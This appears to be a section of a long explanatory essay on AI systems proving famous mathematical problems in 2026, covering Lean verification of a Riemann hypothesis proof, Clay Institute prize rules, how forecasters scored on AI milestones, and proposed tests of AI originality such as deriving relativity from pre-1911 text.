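| lean4lean, file by file | about 21:55 | All accepted, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |

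Sutherland also ruled out two ways of cheating. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, so a dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it immediately. According to the log, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An author could also tamper with Mathlib, for example by changing the definition of the zeta function, but the copy used for the proof matched the official one byte for byte.

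Early in the afternoon of November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They added that the checkers had worked from an exported file in which no malicious code could run. By comparison, Hales's referees had spent years on the Kepler proof.

Claude was involved in both finding and checking the proof. It helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's coding tool. This overlap would be a serious problem if the verdict depended on con-leche or on Sutherland alone, but nanoda and lean4lean are older programs by other developers, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Anyone can also repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. For the theorem to be unproved, several separately written programs would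 have to contain errors that this proof happened to trigger.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires none of these checks before awarding a prize. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which dates from September 2018, sets out the following sequence.

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or an outlet that the institute approves as an equivalent, publishes a complete solution.
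2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine the solution rigorously.
3. The institute decides whether the solution has achieved general acceptance. It may consider how many independent articles, conferences and awards have dealt with the solution, and how good they are.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it and reports.
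5. The institute decides whether to award the prize, and to whom.

The institute may relax the conditions an outlet must meet if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. It was flexible under an earlier version of the rules: Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Under the current rules, a paper on the Riemann proof published tomorrow could not win before December 2028, though the institute is free to change the rules.

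A correct and accepted solution may still not win a prize. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else published earlier, and it may include that person in the award. If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. The dispute over Navier–Stokes could therefore affect the award even though nobody doubts the proof. The rules provide for one winner, several solvers or their heirs, and do not mention AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. That intention has limited effect because the institute accepts no submissions and decides for itself which published solutions to consider.

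On December 4, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute neither awarded nor refused the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. It described the road from Alpöge's announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous and promised to follow it closely. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but defended the principles behind them, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, "We haven't decided", as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

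The institute's position is slightly stricter than its rules, which require general acceptance and rigorous examination but do not include the word "understanding". The rules had little need for it in 2018, because mathematicians were unlikely to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them understood. In November 2026 they accepted such a proof because the checkers had accepted it.

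### Is a solution only a proxy?

The 25 Fields medallists had raised the same issue in September, when they called solutions only a proxy for understanding and objected that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Proofs were a good proxy as long as a person had to learn something new to find one and others could learn it by reading the proof. If a machine can produce a proof without anybody learning much, the proof is no longer good evidence of understanding.

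The Riemann proof appeared ten weeks after the medallists' declaration and illustrates their point. Alpöge had the AI write the argument out in ordinary language, and he described the result as "some massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Reading its 250,000 pages at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years. Alpöge said he was still absorbing the mathematics, and he plans to write a proper version once he can simplify the argument.

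The natural reply to the medallists is that a checked proof settles the question, regardless of who understands it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of these results became unconditional in November. A number theorist who relies on one of them needs to know only that the hypothesis is true, just as an engineer can use a theorem without reading its proof.

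The reply is correct, but the medallists had not denied any of this. How much it matters depends on how much people wanted the answer itself, apart from the method used to reach it. Most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true changed few minds, and much of what they hoped to gain from a proof was the new method. By contrast, most experts had expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be true, so just learning that it is false told them a great deal.

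The claim that AI proofs harm mathematics is harder to assess because understanding may come later. OpenAI's October proof about Landau–Siegel zeros is an encouraging case, since mathematicians greatly simplified it within about a month. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who wrote the three-page version, said he had been aiming for more elementary methods, and this made the proof shorter. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. This is a good way to learn a proof, much like asking a colleague about their paper.

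Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to prove the same result, and even with a three-page version of the proof, he can no longer be the first to do so. He told the magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

The Riemann proof will be a harder test. Its Lean code soon became much shorter, but shorter code need not make an idea clearer, and Rubinstein's guide still relies on the code for essential steps. Mathematicians certainly want an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Additional formal proofs will not meet that demand. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, well-coordinated effort to formalize the subject but warn that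 doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

### Choosing a standard

Correctness is the best standard for measuring what AI can do, because it depends on the proof and not on how quickly people can understand it. A sensible test would require specialists to vet the formal statement and several independent checkers to accept the whole proof. A proof can pass such a test within a day, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. However, the test establishes when the proof was checked, not when it was discovered. OpenAI had a Lean proof of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 17 but announced the result on October 26, so outsiders learned of the ability at least nine days late.

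This standard applies only to results that people can state formally. For a claim about a new material or drug, specialists have to accept the evidence, which may take years. The claim can also lose that acceptance later, as happened when chemists re-examined the A-Lab's 41 compounds.

Acceptance and understanding are better measures of how a discovery changes its field. Acceptance shows whether other researchers are willing to build on the result. Understanding is harder to date, but one good sign would be a mathematician using the chain of theta lifts to solve a problem unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. Both would come too late to serve as a warning about AI, since the version of Claude that helped find the Riemann proof will be at least two years old by the time the Clay Mathematics Institute could award a prize for it.

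## How well did forecasters predict these results?

Almost everyone who gave a date or probability for AI solving a major open problem expected it to happen well after 2026. Many of them underestimated AI, but some had answered questions whose conditions are still unmet, because the rules require a decision by the Clay Mathematics Institute or a journal paper. The same number can therefore be a good or bad forecast depending on how the question was worded.

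### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They predicted when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. Each researcher considered only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Two of the tasks were proving mathematical theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today" and solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

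The combined forecast gave an even chance of publishable theorems within 22 years, by 2045, and of a solution to a long-standing problem within 27 years, by 2050. No other task had a later date, so the researchers apparently thought great mathematics would be one of the last things AI mastered. They expected AI to wire a new house by 2040, and they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

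Surveys have no formal resolution, but both events have happened. Timothy Gowers judged the unit distance proof of May 2026 good enough for a top journal, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Under the survey's definition, the second task was feasible even earlier, because a laboratory that finished in September 2026 could presumably have done the work within a year of September 2025. The researchers had expected it to take 27 years, but it took less than three.

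The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half estimated the probability within three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. An even chance of machines outperforming people at everything was 17 years away under the first method and 34 under the second. The published figures give the two methods equal weight. If the effect was as large for long-standing problems, even the more optimistic half didn't expect a solution until the early 2040s.

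A later survey was less accurate. Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a solution to a problem of this kind, four years later than in the earlier survey. Five months before they were surveyed, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four-year shift may be noise, but the researchers had evidently not concluded from the Olympiad result that famous problems would be solved soon.

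### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Math Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems have known solutions, so winning gold is a much easier milestone than solving an open problem. It is also much easier to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about when an AI might win gold in November 2021 and published their predictions early the next year. According to Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold by the 2025 contest below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

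Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money, as Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI won, that person would give Christiano's views only about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (92/84). Christiano later conceded that readers need not adjust so much, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

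In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The two had never quite agreed on the deadline, but the July result made the difference unimportant. Yudkowsky had written of a capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano, in a comment on Manifold, preferred to count only an AI built before the contest.

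Yudkowsky won, although his forecast still made gold look unlikely. He gave 16 percent as a minimum, so his actual estimate may have been higher. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at less than 4 percent, and both models failed to solve it. He had also said in advance that he would revise his views less if an AI won gold without solving that problem, because an easy set of problems could let a fairly weak system win. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) supports his caution. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, so the medal gave little information about how fast AI was improving.

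### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. For four AI results, it gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

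| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists were too optimistic on other topics. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. Specialists also predicted a lower price than superforecasters did for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the actual price stayed above both forecasts. The specialists'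 better AI forecasts may reflect greater knowledge of AI, or just more optimism about technology in general.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat that rule.

The organizers also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is limited evidence about AI, since most of the 38 questions concerned other subjects. But it weakens the argument that people who predicted the Olympiad result must also be right about catastrophe, whether they think the risk is high or low.

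### The LEAP panel's question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which included 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. In the second round, panellists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

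The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how the question resolves. AI's help is substantial if five mathematicians specializing in the field would agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, after its two-year wait.

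For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among the panel's superforecasters. For 2040, the median expert gave 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2027 figure came almost entirely from the institute's rules. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two-year waiting period ended. He noted that seven years had passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture.

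In his forecast for 2030, Mayland found the historical record discouraging, because people had worked on the seven problems for about a century on average and had solved one. He did not know whether scores on mathematical benchmarks were relevant, since a Millennium problem requires deep thought over a very long time. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A problem that people had failed to solve for a century might therefore not be as hard for AI.

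Mayland's forecast was influenced most by a remark that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in early 2025. Hassabis said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He then did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. He gave a probability of 80 percent for 2040 because he thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by then.

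Hassabis's remark turned out to be an excellent clue. A year and a half from early 2025 is mid-2026, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Mayland was surprised that the other panellists had not given the remark more weight. He thought some might not have seen it, and that the institute's rules might have lowered their forecasts, which he considered reasonable.

The LEAP question remains open for all three dates. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, because two years from the Navier–Stokes announcement is September 2028. The answer for 2030 is uncertain. If the institute takes seven years again, it will award the prize in 2033.

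### One forecast, two scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

A forecaster might give AI a 20 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by some deadline. If by then an AI has produced a computer-checked proof but the Clay institute has not yet ruled on it, the forecast's score depends on what counts as a solution. If a checked proof counts, the outcome is 1 and the forecast gets a poor score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If only the institute's ruling counts, the outcome is 0 and the forecast gets a very good score of (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The table shows scores calculated in the same way for forecasts by the LEAP panel, Mayland and Todd.

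| Forecast | Deadline | Score if a checked proof counts | Score if the institute has not ruled by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Todd, 7% | 2027 | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| LEAP experts' median, about 20% | 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 2030 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The question's wording affects the forecasters' ranking as well as their scores. For 2030, Mayland beats the median expert if a checked proof counts, but loses if the question requires a ruling from the institute and there hasn't been one by then. Todd calls his own forecast of 7 percent "woefully off", which is fair if a checked proof counts. But he was on the LEAP panel, and if 7 percent was his answer to its question, he will probably get a nearly perfect score.

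Forecasters with very different expectations of AI could have given the same 20 percent forecast. One might have given AI a 25 percent chance of solving a problem early enough and the institute an 80 percent chance of then ruling in time. Another might have put those chances at 80 and 25 percent. Both would have answered 20 percent, the product of the two chances, but only the second would have foreseen the events of 2026.

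### Metaculus and the Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Its users had asked about the Millennium problems in several ways. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) concerns whether an AI or a human will solve the next problem. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) sets a deadline of July 2025. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) has the strictest wording and also requires the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal.

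| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Prediction | Answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve one before July 2025? | November 2024 | 73 | 1% | No |
| Will AI solve the next one? | November 2025 | 230 | 38% | Yes, if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts |
| When will anyone solve the next one? | November 2025 | 61 | September 2031 | September 2026, if a checked proof counts |
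| When will an AI working independently solve one and have the proof in a journal? | June 2026 | 17 | December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 | Not yet |
| When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | November 2025 | 21 | December 2059 | November 2026, if a checked proof counts |

The 1 percent forecast was right, with a Brier score of 0.0001. But the Navier–Stokes proof came only 14 months after the deadline, so a good score on a short-term question isn't evidence that the forecasters understood where AI was heading. The 38 percent forecast scores 0.38 if OpenAI's proof counts, which is worse than a 50 percent forecast would have scored. Still, it shows that in late 2025 many people took seriously the idea that AI would solve the next problem before humans did.

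The strict question is the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof on its own, and three months is a very short time for a journal to referee 166 pages. People could also dispute whether agents that several mathematicians coordinated were "operating independently". The Riemann proof would probably fail the independence requirement even if a journal published it, because Alpöge guided the work.

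Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis moved quickly but not quickly enough. The Metaculus date that Mowshowitz reproduces was in the 2040s in July 2026 and near 2035 just before the announcement. Together with the 2059 in the table, this suggests that the expected date moved about 24 years closer in a single year. The forecasters had good reasons to revise, above all OpenAI's proof in October that a quarter of the strip has no zeros. But steady movement in one direction is a warning sign that forecasters are revising too slowly, because anyone who expects to lower an estimate again next month has reason to lower it now.

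Claude did worse. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast in which it gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus date implied an even chance of a proof within nine years. If the chance is the same each day until a proof appears, that works out to about 0.8 percent over the next 40 days, or 16 times Claude's figure. Claude later recognized that its largest mistake was to ignore that the question was itself evidence, since a person who asks about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the next few weeks may have heard that one exists.

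### Why were the forecasts wrong?

Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI is clearest on questions that are settled by a number rather than by an institution's ruling. The original FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of them by 2030. Todd expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. According to his October 24 article, AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

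Todd finds the same pattern elsewhere. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete 80% of software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things that leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

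Todd's scoring is informal, since he chose which forecasts to revisit and some were remarks not framed as formal predictions. He includes some evidence against his headline. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion looked too high, and progress had been only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. Most forecasters had also been right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by then.

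He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by the same number of points in each period. If scores go from 2 to 4 percent in one period, the same rate of progress would take them from 10 to 20 percent in a later one, not from 10 to 12.

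Neither reason fully explains the surprise about open problems. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Many people probably shared this assumption, and it was reasonable until the spring of 2026. Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score because it rises gradually, but the number of Millennium problems solved by AI stayed at zero until the first was solved, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Nor could they use a base rate from a century of human effort to predict how AI would do.

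Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores were often quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The two clear misses were both underestimates. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

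Strict criteria explain other apparent failures, especially on the LEAP question and the Metaculus question that requires a journal. A low probability for 2030 may have been sensible, given how slowly the Clay institute works. Strict criteria don't explain the error of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, because their question was about what a laboratory could do. Even if it had required a two-year wait, that would not explain a date that was 24 years too late.

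The last cause is that many forecasts were out of date or came from very few people. Only 17 people had answered the strict Metaculus question, and 21 had answered the one that included the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not update their predictions, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Surveys can also be out of date by the time they are published. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon". The LEAP forecasts for the Millennium problems also date from 2025, before a language model had solved any well-known open problem.

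A betting market's probability that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in the week of the Riemann announcement and the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. Markets in which people bet money should be less prone to outdated forecasts, because anyone who notices an outdated price can profit by correcting it. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low, but he considered the rise an overreaction. He also called the market's 16 percent chance of a verified answer within 37 days too high, and its prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low to make sense. P versus NP was still open in early December, about 13 months before the 2028 deadline.

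## Can the milestone be written as a question that resolves cleanly?

Forecasts about the Millennium problems were hard to score because the questions depended on the Clay institute's timetable or on words such as "independently". Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who explained his LEAP forecasts, told the Forecasting Research Institute that a badly defined question can lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Better wording can remove most of this confusion, but it can't provide evidence of who had the ideas.

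### An illustrative question

The following draft is only an illustration, and no forecasting site has adopted it.

> Will AI systems solve at least 20 of the 100 listed problems in 2027? On January 1, 2027, the organizers publish a file of the 100 open problems that papers from before 2026 mention most often, leaving out any that somebody has already solved or for which they cannot name a test. The file gives the exact wording of each problem and the test that would settle it, and names five judges whom no AI company pays. Nobody may change the file afterwards. A solution must prove or disprove the statement in the file, or show that the usual axioms cannot decide it. A solution to a scientific question must pass the test in the file. Special cases, better bounds, results that assume an unproved conjecture, and problems whose solution somebody published before 2027 do not count. People may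 state the problem, give the system access to the published literature, tell it to continue, and check or rewrite the result, but they may not suggest an approach or a step of the argument. Within 30 days of announcing a solution, the developer gives the judges every message between people and the system, including those from failed attempts. Without this record, a solution counts only if an independent team gives the same system the wording in the file and it solves the problem again. In mathematics, either specialists approve a formal statement and two independently written programs accept the whole proof, or three specialists with no ties to the developer confirm the proof in writing. In science, people with no ties to the developer carry out the test. The developer must publish the solution by December 31, 2027, and the checks must finish by June 30, 2028. The judges vote on any disputed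 solution and publish their reasons.

Freezing the wording matters as much as freezing the choice of problems. Another LEAP question asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars with "SAE Level 4" automation or higher. Mayland checked how consistent SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels, had been in the past. If SAE might change its definition before the deadline, he would have to forecast the definition as well as the share of trips.

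The threshold of 20 is a compromise. If people and AI together kept solving 32 percent of the remaining problems every six months, as they did in late 2026, they would solve about 54 of 100 new problems in a year. The problems still open are probably harder, and the rules on human help would exclude many solutions, so informed people could reasonably disagree about whether AI will reach 20. A threshold of one would be useless because almost everyone would give it a probability near 100 percent.

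The definition of a solution excludes results that cover only special cases, which made up more than a quarter of the results in OpenAI's October release. But it has to include proofs that a question is undecidable, because that was the outcome of the first problem on Hilbert's list.

The rule on human help forbids suggesting an approach or a step, because those contain the pivotal ideas. It allows access to the literature but not a hand-picked paper, since choosing the one crucial paper can be a hint. Google's AI co-scientist had such a paper in its prompt when it explained how DNA spreads between bacteria. The developer gives its records to the judges but need not publish them, because companies guard their prompts. A developer that refuses to share its records can still succeed through an independent rerun.

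The question needs two routes to confirmation because some statements, such as the Hodge conjecture, are still very hard to write in Lean. Neither route depends on a journal or a prize committee. Because checking has a separate deadline, a proof published on December 30 can still count if the checkers need another week. A company can still keep a solution secret past the deadline, so the question measures what AI has publicly done, which may be less than what it can do.

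The judges have to decide whether a person suggested an approach, and they can check the record instead of guessing what would have happened without the AI.

### Six cases

Suppose that organizers had published a list of this kind a year before each of six well-known results, with a suitable deadline.

| Case | Counts? | What decides it | Where judges could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | No | Human help: people supplied the approach | Whether specialists could confirm a calculation that nobody could read, though this would not change the answer |
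| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Probably not | List: too few papers mentioned it | If it had been on the list, whether McCune's search settings were part of the approach |
| Unit distance conjecture, 2026 | Yes, if OpenAI handed over its record | Solution: the model disproved Erdős's statement | Very little, unless the record showed hints |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, 2026 | Unclear | Human help: people directed the agents | Whether choosing a related problem to start from counts as suggesting an approach |
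| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | No | Human help: Alpöge suggested combining two ideas | Very little, since the evidence is his own account |
| Protein structure prediction (AlphaFold 2), 2020 | Unclear | Human help: people designed the program for this task | Whether designing a specialized program counts as supplying the approach |

Slightly different wording in the file could have reversed two of these answers. If the question had been how fast the largest number of unit distances grows, the 2026 counterexample would not have counted, because it shows only that Erdős's answer was wrong. AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final shape, so it would have failed if the question had been how a protein folds.

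Trying the draft on old cases also shows how to improve it. A rule that the same system must be able to attempt every problem on the list would clearly exclude AlphaFold and EQP. For Navier–Stokes, the rule could let people assign agents to a listed problem but not choose an intermediate one. The judges would then only have to find out whether a person or an agent chose the Euler problem. OpenAI's records should show this, but the judges would need software to search 2.7 million messages.

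The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count because the question is about what AI can do without human ideas, and Alpöge says he contributed some. Many people would find this exclusion absurd. The organizers could ask a second question with the same list and no limit on human help. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much of the progress AI is expected to make alone.

Disputes over individual solutions matter less if the question asks whether AI has solved a certain number of problems than if it asks about a single problem. Suppose the question required at least 20 solutions. If AI had 30 clear solutions and six doubtful ones, the answer would be yes however the judges voted on the doubtful ones. The disputes would affect the outcome only if the number of clear solutions was just below 20.

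### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

The draft tests whether AI can answer questions that people have posed, but Demis Hassabis wants to test for something more original. According to 张, he proposed at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that somebody train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911, then test whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a system that passed this test to be AGI. In an interview excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked for either such a system or one that could invent a game like Go.

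Relativity is much easier to judge than a new game, because physicists know the right equations. They could also ask the system to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that the orbit's closest point to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives that figure without any adjustable numbers.

The 1911 cutoff is a problem, however, because a system trained on everything up to then would have read part of the answer. In 1907 Einstein had published one of the theory's main ideas, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed room, and by the middle of 1911 he had used it to argue that gravity bends light. *LLMs can't jump*, by Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as its main example to argue that a language model could plausibly work out the theory from Einstein's assumptions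 but could not come up with those assumptions. A cutoff in 1906 would test that claim better, although it would leave the system with more to discover.

Several people have trained models on old text, partly with such tests in mind. Michael Hla trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text written before 1900. 张, summarizing a report in *Nature*, says Hla hoped that it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of experimental results and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the results. The thought experiment was a large hint, so even a success with relativity would have been hard to interpret.

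The model talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question as one that such models might eventually answer, but their first tests were simpler. Given a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, talkie wrote some correct ones, but these were single lines or small changes to the examples. Its best-known success was turning a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

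Keeping later knowledge out is difficult because archives misdate some documents and old books often come with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, yet talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its later training also used modern Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. A few leaks would be tolerable for most historical research, but in the relativity test, one modern preface to a collection of physics papers could give away the answer.

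In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,344 historical events to test their model's knowledge of the past and to check for leaks of information from after its cutoff. This test can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, because a model with no knowledge of later wars may still have been trained on a later equation.

The main cost is collecting and cleaning old text, and money may not be enough because the supply is limited. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion from before 1931, which they think would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model could not do research mathematics, and there is even less text from before 1911. Much of the text is also of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions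 learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. Also, talkie learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein published his early papers on gravity in German.

A failure would therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can be original. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found that models trained only on historical text were the best at judging which answers fit a period, but could not compete with commercial models at writing answers. A historical model might fail to derive relativity just because it is a weak model. Success would be impressive, provided nobody found that later text had leaked into its training data.

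Easier substitutes exist, but they have their own faults. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to solve them. This makes recall harder, but a model trained on the solution may still recognize the puzzle.

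A simulated world with invented laws would avoid the problem, because no text contains the answer. 张 describes an experiment that comes close. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model data from many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. Replacing Newton's law with one that nobody has ever proposed would make the test almost leak-proof, and it would cost far less than building a library of the world before 1911. But people would still decide what data to provide, and noticing which facts need explaining was part of Einstein's achievement.

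### Solving quantum gravity and explaining why

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a different test during a public conversation in Berlin on September 24, 2025. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote Altman's favourite book, joined by video. Altman asked Deutsch whether he would accept that a future model, "GPT-8", was generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

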